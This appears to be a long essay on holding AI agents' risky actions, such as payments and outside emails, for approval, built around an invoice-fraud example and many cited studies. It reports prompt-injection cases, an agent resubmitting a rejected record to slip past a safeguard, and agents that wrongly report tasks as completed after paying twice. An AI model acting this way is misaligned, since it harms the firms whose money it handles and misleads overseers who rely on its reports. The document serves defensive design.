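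Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who made a shell rule made a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half did, which would be roughly a quarter of all active users. Either way, the trend is upward, by about five percentage points every five weeks.

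A rule that allows all Python commands specifies the tool but not the target. It resembles the email default of accepting everything from an IP address after one retry, but a mistake here can do more harm because the next command might delete a database. Anthropic's automatic reviewer therefore sets aside rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

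The reviewer can also generalise too far from an earlier approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had already approved a similar action.

Three parts of greylisting therefore remain useful for agents: a temporary state between allowing and blocking, a record of what has been seen before, and time for a check. Products already offer the temporary state. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and by default asks the user before an agent writes or deletes anything.

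The retry test should not carry over to AI agents, and there is a precedent for dropping it. *SPAM over Internet Telephony and how to deal with it* (2008) describes greylisting for internet phone calls, in which the system rejects an unknown caller's first attempt and accepts a second one made soon afterwards. It also describes a variant in which calling again does not get the caller through. Instead, the blocked caller goes on a grey list, and the person called reviews the list and decides whether to accept future calls.

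The timber merchant's payment could work the same way. At 09:32 the system finds no record of the new account, stores the payment and returns a "pending" reply with an identifier. If the agent submits the payment again at 10:02, it gets the same reply and identifier. Meanwhile someone at the firm calls the merchant on a number from an old contract. If the merchant confirms the change, the firm releases the payment and the system records that account for that merchant. The system will still hold the agent's next payment to an unfamiliar account.

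## Choosing which actions to hold

If the building firm held every tool call its agent made, the agent would save nobody any time. The firm needs a trigger, which is a rule for choosing which calls to hold. Greylisting has only one trigger, an unfamiliar sender. A system for agents can also hold actions that could do a lot of harm or would be hard to undo. The payment to the timber merchant's new account sets off all three triggers, since the firm has never paid that account, €18,400 is a lot of money, and the firm would struggle to recover it from a thief. Many harmful actions set off only one or two, so a system with a single trigger will miss some of them.

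### Unfamiliar, high-impact or hard to undo

A check against remembered values, such as Agent-Sentry's allowlist, would hold this payment. But if the agent added a zero and paid €184,000 to the merchant's old account, the payment would go through because that account is familiar. The check would also hold nearly harmless actions, such as filing an invoice in a folder for a new building project.

The firm could instead hold every payment above €10,000. This would catch both payments, but a thief could get around it by sending two invoices for €9,200 each. Harm is also hard to estimate when an action has no price. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared several triggers on recordings of attacks against agents. A rule that held only high-severity actions would have caught all six attacks they could trace in a simulated bank, but none of the 14 in a simulated Slack workspace.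 In 11 of those 14, the action the rule missed was a web request, which looks harmless but can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

A trigger based on how hard an action is to undo would hold the payment to the new account, but it would also hold most of the agent's other payments. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tested such a rule. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches a hand-written table for steps that would reverse the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a reversal that leaves a cost such as a cancellation fee scores less, and a change with irreversible effects scores 0. The sequence takes the lowest step score, and the system refuses any call that scores below 0.8.

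The rule was tested with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models with the airline tasks but only one with the shop tasks. In the shop, the calls it blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may have good reason to request. One model's average score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

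Kang and colleagues' system refused these calls, whereas a hold would have let someone approve them. The test therefore probably overstates the drawbacks of using the trigger to hold actions. It may also overstate the benefit of judging reversibility. In a separate airline test with one model, a version that had no information about usable reversals, and so refused nearly every change, improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

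Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them. Suppose the agent replaces the merchant's account number in the firm's supplier list instead of paying the new account directly. Anyone in the office can restore the old number in seconds, but if that night's payments use the list, the money will be gone by morning.

### Five classes of reversibility

Many actions fall between reversible and irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

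| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Run |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Run, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, with an acceptable result | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
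| R4, irreversible | No action would be enough | Never run without explicit approval |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A version history or a copy made before the action must hold a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that records the old value meets the first condition but may not meet the other two.

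The edit to the supplier list could meet all three conditions if the firm keeps old versions and the agent is allowed to restore them. Once the bank has acted on the new number, the third condition fails. The payment would be R3 at best, because the firm would need help from its bank and perhaps from the recipient to get the money back. If a thief had already emptied the receiving account, the payment would be R4.

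The class depends on a tool's arguments as well as its name. The system gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, then applies rules that lower the class for specific uses known to be safer. It treats a tool it doesn't recognise as R4. Waghmare and Sufi advise against lowering a class just because a call contains no obviously dangerous word. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call a function that does more.

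They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In the resulting registry, 333 tools (62%) are in R0, 115 (21%) are in R4, and only 88 are in the three classes between. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something are in R4. Their software asks for approval for tools in R2 or above, which would cover 172 tools, or about a third.

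MCP tools can carry their own labels, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it deals with the outside world. These labels don't always match the registry's classes, though using them directly would save a lot of work. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable labels for 481 of the tools and converted them into classes. The result differed from the registry's class for 118 tools (24.5%), and was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33. The labels cannot express R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were misclassified by the registry's standard.

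Many of these differences would not change whether the system asks for approval, but 61 would. If the system followed the labels, it would ask for approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the registry, and it would let through 20 that require approval under the registry. Ten tools that count as read-only by their own labels are in R4 in the registry.

It isn't clear which source is right. The registry is a draft that its makers wrote with help from AI. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a coauthor and had seen the AI's suggestions, so the ratings weren't independent and the match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy.

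The figure also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool although these classes are rare. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74%. Ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in R1 to R3. The system would let R1 tools run without approval, but the review moved 30 of the 31 to classes that require it.

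These results suggest that actions that change nothing or that nobody can undo are fairly easy to recognise. Actions that are safe to run because someone could restore the earlier state are much harder to identify. The two sets of ratings often differed over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, and a tool's description may not include this information.

### What the triggers would have caught

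Waghmare and Sufi also tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks. The agent did ordinary work in 1,209 of them and encountered a prompt injection in the other 949. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given rule would have paused the agent to ask for approval.

Their main rule considers both a call's class and what the agent has done earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared this rule with the high-severity rule and a plain read/write rule, which lets an agent read freely but requires approval before the agent changes anything.

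| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a pause, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session-aware rule would have held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more approval points. But both rules would have paused an agent often, about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only about 15% of the successful harmless runs would have finished without a pause.

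The rule caught all 29 attacks in the analysis, but this does not mean it would have prevented every successful attack. Attackers achieved their goal in 47 of the recorded runs, and Waghmare and Sufi left out 18 of these because they could not connect the attack to a particular action. If the rule had missed all 18, it would have caught 62% of the successful attacks. The test also did not involve holding any actions. A reviewer might have approved some of the 29 actions, and an agent that had to wait might have reached the same goal another way. All the runs came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much less capable than current models.

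The result also depends heavily on how web requests are classified. All 11 additional catches came from treating a web request as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, their rule held 18 of the 29 actions, with 1,891 approval points in the harmless runs, almost the same as the read/write rule. In these recordings, the five classes caught no more attacks than asking before every change, and the improvement came from tracking what the agent had already read.

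### Undoing an action instead of holding it

A firm may not need to hold an action that it can reliably undo. The agent can keep working, and somebody can repair any mistakes afterwards. This avoids both the wait and the interruption, so a hold is worthwhile mainly when undoing the action would fail or come too late.

The simplest way to prepare for an undo is to save a copy first. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that saves a snapshot before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. The snapshot includes the file's contents and metadata, and the user can restore it with a command. By default, the system keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. An agent that changes a hundred files in a morning could therefore cause the system to discard an earlier snapshot that someone still needs.

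Fokou tested how well the system blocks harmful actions, but not how well it recovers from them. With default settings, it blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks. One of the three that got through deleted a temporary file, which a snapshot might have restored. Another sent data to a web address, which a snapshot could not have undone. Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

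Reversing some changes takes more than a copy of a file. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for several agents that work on the same data or machines at once. The system may need to reverse one agent's change because another agent should have gone first. Each tool that changes something therefore has three steps: "prepare" saves whatever a reversal would need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, "prepare" saves the database's structure and contents before the deletion destroys them.

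In one test, an AI model built tools of this kind for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and found a working reversal for all 12 tools that made changes. Lyu and colleagues found no such reversal for payments and external email, so their system uses a form of hold. It refuses these calls until every agent earlier in the order has finished, then tells the waiting agent that it may proceed. The system therefore never needs to reverse a payment to put the agents' work in order, but it does not check whether the account number is right.

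Even a successful reversal can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, then edited another paragraph as a colleague might, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. The third method merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

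The same problem arose in other programs. In Git, a standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. In a small database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it. The database then matched its original state, so an automatic comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

Recovery can also depend on details that the agent's tool call does not include. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor. These were small, hand-picked tests, so they show that an undo can fail in these ways but not how often.

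Undoing an action gets harder with time, because other people build on the result. A hold avoids this problem, since nobody can build on a change that hasn't happened. But that includes the agent, which is a serious drawback if the agent needs to edit a file and then test it.

A system can get round this by letting the agent work on a private copy. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does so for changes to local files, and holds messages and other external actions in a queue. When the task is ready, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and the danger appears only when the system connects the steps.

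Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm was done, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favours Cordon because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around risks that build up over several steps and built the versions of the rival defences themselves. Still, the design combines both methods sensibly, using undo for local work and holding only what would leave the system.

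### Why payments and disclosures resist undo

Payments usually fail the second condition for exact restoration. Once the money is in somebody else's account, the firm can't take it back on its own authority. It can only compensate, which means offsetting the payment with a further action, such as asking for a refund. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that after a mistaken payment, the software running an agent has only a possible compensation and an idempotency identifier, a code that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. The identifier can stop the firm from paying the same invoice twice, but it can't recover a payment to the wrong account. The paper argues that outside services need redesigning so that they can reverse everything a particular task has done.

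Whether compensation works depends on who has the money. If the new account really belongs to the timber merchant, the merchant can return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill, but if it belongs to a thief, the firm may get nothing back. The firm therefore can't tell how reversible the payment is until it knows whose account it is, which the second check is meant to establish. Until then, it makes sense to assume the account belongs to a thief.

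Familiarity matters because a supplier that the firm has paid for three years is likely to correct a mistake, regardless of how trustworthy the agent is. A payment to the supplier's usual account could reasonably count as R2, while the same amount sent to an unknown account would be R3 or R4.

Disclosures fail the third condition because an outsider has already received the information. People who read a public post still know what it said after the firm deletes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email, which can't be unsent. An apology or a new password may limit the damage but can't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

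This is strict, since most emails to outsiders are harmless. If the firm's agent sends suppliers routine payment confirmations, each one would need approval. The firm could avoid this with a narrow rule that allows a fixed message to known addresses. Those emails would still be irreversible, but they would be much less likely to reveal anything they shouldn't.

Few systems offer a way to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It also notes that payments and messages often cannot literally be undone, because their consequences are in systems the agent does not own.

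### Risk tiers in practice

Companies that deploy agents generally need something simpler than five classes. The Amazon Web Services guideline *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval.

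AWS recommends writing the tiers as rules enforced by a gateway between the agent and its tools, so the limits do not depend on the agent's memory. An automatic filter first removes actions that break a fixed policy, leaving the doubtful cases for human reviewers. The guidance reports no test of the tiers and leaves each company to decide which actions are high-risk.

The middle tier is useful only if the operator can still intervene after learning of the action. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue similarly that a checkpoint comes too late if the payment or message has already gone. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 40 clearly described how agents use tools, but only six made clear where an action could be stopped for a check, and only two clearly described recovery. The study covers what developers publish, so some systems may have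 controls that their documents leave out.

AWS's tiers do not include familiarity. If the firm applied them literally to the invoice agent, nearly every payment would need approval, because payments are hard to reverse. The firm could reduce the number of approvals by adding familiarity and a budget, as in this example.

| Action | Familiar? | Possible harm | Can the firm undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
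| Match an invoice to an order | Yes | Very small | Nothing to undo | Run |
| File an invoice in a new folder | No | Small | Yes | Run and notify |
| Pay €900 to a supplier's usual account | Yes | Small | Probably, through the supplier | Run within a monthly budget |
| Pay €184,000 to a supplier's usual account | Yes | Large | Probably, but slowly | Hold |
| Change a supplier's account number | No | Large | Only until the next payment | Hold |
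| Pay €18,400 to a new account | No | Large | Perhaps not | Hold |

The firm would hold the new account number even though it could easily restore the old one, because the next payment might go out before anyone noticed. The budget should cover all the agent's payments together, since twenty mistaken payments of €900 cost as much as one of €18,000.

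## How an action is held, released or cancelled

At 09:32 the building firm's system puts the €18,400 payment to the new account on hold. The payment must wait, unchanged, until somebody decides whether to release or cancel it. Then it must happen exactly once or not at all, which is hard to ensure because the firm's records can change during the wait and the bank's reply can get lost.

### The states of a hold

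A program between the agent and the bank tool intercepts the call before it runs. It saves the tool's name and the exact arguments, so that the bank later receives what the checker approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for tools in company software, also saves the particular records that the arguments refer to. For example, the agent might ask to pay "the timber merchant" and leave the account number to a lookup. If the program looked up the number only after approval, anyone who edited the supplier list during the wait could redirect the payment.

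The program then sends the agent a "pending" reply and notifies the checker. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
when the agent calls a tool:
    if the call needs no hold: run it
    else if the same call has an unfinished hold: return "pending" and its identifier
    else:
        save the tool, exact arguments, facts to recheck, deadline and a new key
        state = PENDING
        notify the checker
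        return "pending" and the identifier

when the checker answers or the deadline passes:
    if state is not PENDING: stop
    if the checker approved: state = APPROVED
    else: state = CANCELLED, and tell the agent why

when state becomes APPROVED:
    in one indivisible step:
        if permissions or saved facts have changed: state = CANCELLED, and stop
        state = EXECUTING
    send the saved call with its key
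    on success: state = DONE
    on refusal: state = FAILED
    on no clear answer: state = UNKNOWN

when state is UNKNOWN:
    send the same call again with the same key, or ask a person
```

Suppose the merchant confirms the new account by phone and the checker approves the payment at 11:20. If a colleague approves it at almost the same moment, the program ignores the later answer because the hold is no longer PENDING. The program sets the hold's state to EXECUTING before it contacts the bank. If it crashes just afterwards, it will find the hold still marked EXECUTING when it restarts and should treat the state as UNKNOWN, since the payment may or may not have gone out.

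### Pausing the agent or only the action

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's toolkit for building agents pauses the agent's whole run when the model calls a tool that needs approval. The toolkit records an "interruption" instead of running the tool, and returns the pending calls with a saved state. The deploying firm's application approves or rejects each call and passes the state back, and the same run continues from where it stopped.

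The application can store the saved state in a database and reload it hours later in a different process. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that if several calls are waiting, the application can resolve some and leave the rest pending. OpenAI's Python guide also recommends storing a version marker, because the agent's instructions or tools may have changed by the time someone answers.

An approval normally covers one call, but a developer can choose "always approve", which covers every call to that tool for the rest of the run. For a payment tool, that would be a very broad allow rule. The documented steps don't include checking whether the invoice or balance has changed since the run stopped, so the firm would have to build that check into the payment tool.

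*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do on a person's own computer. Each action uses some "energy", which is a budget for computing work. When an action matches a hold rule, PunkGo reserves the energy for it, logs the request and notifies the agent of the hold. It pauses only that action, so the agent can carry on with others.

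If a person approves, PunkGo sends the original action through its full series of checks again, with markers that skip the hold rule and prevent a second charge. These checks confirm that the agent is still active and still has permission for this target. If the person rejects the action, PunkGo keeps 20% of the units it reserved, rounded up, and releases the rest. In one test, it reserved 15 units and kept three. If the user has set a timeout, PunkGo treats its expiry as a rejection.

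The charge covers work PunkGo has already done and discourages an agent from flooding the user with requests. Zhang reasons that free rejections would let an agent test its limits without penalty, while a full charge would punish honest requests. The 20% charge is an adjustable setting based on typical workloads. Zhang leaves hostile agents' responses to it for later work.

PunkGo is seriously limited as a hold because it records actions but doesn't carry them out. An agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, which PunkGo doesn't verify. Holding that report could delay the record of a payment that has already left the bank. A hold protects only if the agent can't bypass it, so the invoice agent, for example, should not also have a browser logged in to the firm's bank.

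### A retry that carries an answer

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps part of greylisting's procedure. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains that many earlier systems kept a connection open while a person decided. If the server restarted or the connection timed out, the paused action was lost. Under the new version, a server that needs a person's answer replies "input required", attaches a sealed record of where it stopped, and closes the connection. The client, the software running the agent, asks the person and then sends the same call again with the answer and the sealed record.

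As in greylisting, the sender keeps the request and resends it later. The retry is useful here because it includes the person's answer. In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent tries to run a script that deletes data from a database. The server signs a record of the database's name, the script's name and the time. It refuses the retry if either name has changed, if someone has altered the record, or if more than five minutes have passed.

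The signature does not cover the answer, so the server has to trust that the client really asked someone. These checks also would not stop the client from sending the same approved retry twice within five minutes, so a payment tool built this way would need its own protection against paying twice.

### Waiting for a condition

Some holds can end without a human decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, published in June 2026, describes an operation called "defer", which takes a condition and a deadline. If the condition becomes true before the deadline, the action goes ahead. If the deadline passes first, the system evaluates the action again and may choose a different response, often a pause or a referral to a person.

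For the invoice, the condition could be the bank's confirmation that the account belongs to the timber merchant, with a deadline of 15:00. If the bank confirmed this at 11:20, the system would release the payment. Without confirmation by the deadline, it would refer the payment to the finance manager. Because the deadline neither approves nor rejects the payment, "defer" is safer than a plain timer.

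The same design has a "pause" operation, which also waits for a condition and can have a timeout. But when the timeout passes, the agent resumes, and only a later check could stop the payment. A developer who confused the two operations might release payments that nobody had confirmed.

The firm also has to choose a condition that a thief can't satisfy. An email from the merchant confirming the new account would be a poor choice, because a thief who can read the merchant's email may also be able to send from it. The architecture's partial implementation tests only the core of the decision engine, so it gives no evidence of how well deferral works with live agents.

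### When the facts change during the wait

PunkGo's repeated checks would stop the payment if the agent had lost its permission by 11:20, but they would not detect that somebody had already paid the invoice by hand. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with a file. An agent session read the file and requested approval to overwrite it. While that request was waiting, another session got approval and saved a newer version.

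When the earlier request was released, the software checked who was asking, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permission rules, and found them all in order. It did not check the version of the file, so the old text replaced the new. This was a single run designed to produce the fault, but it shows that an approval can become outdated without anyone withdrawing it.

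One remedy is to tie the approval to the facts behind it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that links each approval to the current state of the task, the version of the agent's plan and a single execution. In the paper's invoice example, someone blocks the supplier after the payment has been approved, and the approval stops working. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used just before execution begins, so a crash cannot make it valid again.

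In a database, EffectMatch makes a change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and makes the result permanent only if the list matches what the firm approved. This catches side effects such as an automatic notification that nobody asked for. On 206 public test tasks, it allowed every correct change and blocked all the incorrect ones that Zhang and colleagues tried. A bank transfer can't be previewed this way, so the firm has to check it before sending the payment.

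Other payments can also use up the available money during the wait. Suppose the agent may spend €30,000 during the rest of the week. While the €18,400 payment waits, the agent pays €15,000 in routine bills. Only €15,000 is left, so a recheck at 11:20 would cancel a payment that the checker has just approved. The program could instead reserve the €18,400 at 09:32. The payment could then go through once approved, but the agent would have only €11,600 for routine bills, and some of them would have to wait even if the held invoice turned out to be fraudulent.

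*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) compares rechecking with reservations in a simulation where teams share budgets. A tenth of transfers wait one second for approval while other transfers compete for the same budgets. Every waiting approval became invalid under rechecking, and none did under reservations. The extra bookkeeping for reservations slowed other work when the system was busy. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait under reservations, compared with 18.0% under rechecking. With eight teams or fewer, all unrelated transfers finished in that time under both methods.

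The failure rate was 100% because the test was built around competing transfers, and a firm with a comfortable budget would see far fewer failures. Reservations also work only for quantities, such as the €18,400. The firm can't reserve a supplier's good standing, so it needs to recheck such facts even when it has reserved the money.

### Paying only once

At 11:21 the program sends the payment, and the connection times out. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid but its reply got lost, or it may still be processing the payment. The obvious precaution is to check the account and pay again only if the payment isn't there.

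Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often agents repeat an action they have already requested, using nine models and simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again.

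Li proves that checking the bank's records is not enough to prevent duplicate payments. Until a delayed payment arrives, the records look the same as if the request had been lost, so a program that would eventually pay again after a lost request will also pay again when the request is merely slow. Preventing this requires a known limit on how long a request can take. When Li used delays of up to two hours, 16% of runs still produced duplicates even though the program waited an hour before checking.

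An idempotency key, the code that lets a bank recognise a repeated request, removes the need to guess. If the bank carries out only one request per key, the program can safely resend the payment until it gets an answer. When Li made keys available for every action, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents resent with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the next, for example by appending "-retry1".

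The pseudocode creates the key along with the hold so that the model cannot lose or change it. The program should also mark a payment as DONE based on the bank's records rather than the agent's report, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

If the bank doesn't accept keys, an UNKNOWN payment should go to a person. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated actions less often when they couldn't look them up (13%) than when they could (about 30%), because without lookup they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting an incomplete record.

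### Steps that depend on the payment

OpenAI's toolkit largely avoids the problem of later steps relying on a held action, because the run stops. *Results and state* notes that the final answer can stay empty until somebody resolves the pending calls. PunkGo and the design in *Agent-First Tool API* let the agent continue, so one doubtful invoice doesn't delay forty others. But the agent may then mark the doubtful invoice as paid, close the purchase order and tell the merchant that the money is on its way, all of which is wrong if the checker cancels the payment.

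*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to control these steps when agents share a memory. A new record starts as "tentative" and becomes "committed" only after passing checks on its evidence, its dates, conflicts with other records and the records it depends on. Before an agent makes an irreversible tool call, a gate looks for records that are still tentative. If it finds any, it blocks the call and gives the reason.

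The firm could keep the record "invoice paid" tentative while the payment is on hold, and the gate would block the message to the merchant. Once the bank confirmed the payment, the record could become committed and the message could go out. If the checker cancelled the payment, MemTX would withdraw the record and trace everything derived from it. It would revoke conclusions, set summaries aside for rebuilding, list reversible actions to undo, and flag irreversible ones as "leaked".

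MemTX does not gate reversible actions, so the agent could still close the purchase order, and MemTX would only log that someone should reopen it. The gate also blocks too much during long holds, because a tentative record blocks irreversible calls whether or not they depend on it. One payment on hold until the afternoon could stop every other payment. The firm would do better to block only the steps that depend on the held payment.

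That requires a reliable record of what depends on what, which agents don't always provide. In one group of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary, sometimes without naming the source, and then acted on it. MemTX and the eight other systems in the comparison failed every such case.

In a separate set of 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX prevented every wrong refund with all five models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the rival that had matched MemTX on the main tests caused harm in a quarter of the refund tasks. Li and colleagues built the tests and most of the rival versions, so the gap might be smaller on other people's tasks.

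In the tests, a retry also defeated the protection. MemTX correctly rejected an outdated record, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. The newer information was already there when that transaction began, so the outdated record no longer counted as late. With three of the five models, this got outdated records past all nine systems. A hold program can fail in the same way if it doesn't keep cancelled payments on file. If the agent proposes one again, the program should show the checker the earlier refusal.

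### Full queues and unanswered requests

A hijacked agent could propose hundreds of payments in a few minutes and hide a harmful one among them. PunkGo limits this by reserving part of the agent's budget for each pending action. If each action reserves 15 units, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units can have at most 66 requests waiting at once, and the charges for rejected requests would use up its budget after about 330 rejections. However, a timeout is charged the same as a rejection, so a slow checker also uses up an honest agent's budget.

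Storing held requests is easier than getting them answered. Cloudflare, for instance, offers approval steps that can wait for months or years, but AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that without a timeout, an agent can stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. It recommends passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer and then falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

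If nobody responds while an action is held, the system can cancel or release it by default. Cancelling can block a legitimate action, such as a payment to a genuine supplier, which is a false alarm. Releasing the action, as a cancellation window does, can let a harmful one through, which is a miss. PunkGo and Caldeira's demonstration both cancel, and OpenAI advises cancelling when a review times out in cybersecurity work.

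The difference between releasing and cancelling unanswered actions is larger when there is an attacker. If the system releases an action when the checker doesn't answer, the attacker benefits from anything that prevents an answer, including a full queue, a public holiday or a notification sent to the wrong address. If the system cancels the action instead, an attacker can still block genuine payments by flooding the checker with requests, but doesn't get the money. The system should therefore release an unanswered action only if a mistaken release would do little harm, or less harm than waiting.

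| Action | If nobody answers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €18,400 to a new account | Cancel | The firm may never recover the money |
| Delete the only copy of old records | Cancel | Nobody can restore them, and the deletion can wait |
| Send a standard payment confirmation to a known supplier | Release | A mistake would do little harm |
| Pay the usual wages to the usual accounts | Release | The staff need the money, and the firm can correct errors next month |
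| Suspend payments to a supplier after a fraud warning | Release | Waiting leaves the firm exposed, and it can lift the suspension later |

If nobody has answered about the timber merchant's invoice by the deadline, the program should cancel the payment. The bill is still owed, so the program should also return the invoice to the accounts office as unpaid and tell the agent not to treat the matter as closed.

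## Human confirmation as the second check

When the system holds the payment to the timber merchant's new account, someone or something has to decide whether to release it. Many agents ask their user, who may not catch a dangerous request. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, 86% approved it. A person can be a good second check only if they know something the agent doesn't, the request helps them use that knowledge, and they are still paying attention.

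### What a person can add

A clerk can check the merchant's invoice against information the agent doesn't have. The clerk may remember the merchant talking about a new bank, and can phone to ask. A clerk who only reads the invoice on a screen sees the same text as the agent and can't tell any better whether the account number is genuine. The manager who told the agent to "pay the invoices" knows what that instruction was meant to cover, and has the authority to accept a risk with the firm's money.

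Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer agents' requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, where the agent was running, and whether the action fitted the task. The last factor concerns intent, which an agent may have misunderstood or a prompt injection may have replaced.

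Sometimes a person can judge an action only by knowing what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless. The user knows about the restriction but can't tell that sending the file would break it without being told how the agent made the file.

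Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has already done. This is a lot to ask of someone who also has their own work to do, and the paper argues that current interfaces don't support it.

### What the request should show

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the presentation of a confirmation request matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, through one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, for example by stating that the agent had built an attachment from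 raw invoice rows.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instruction and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from connecting the facts could be due to chance, since each interface had only 20 users and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Connecting the facts made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. Even with the best interface, people whose only task was to review requests approved nearly a quarter of the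 harmful ones.

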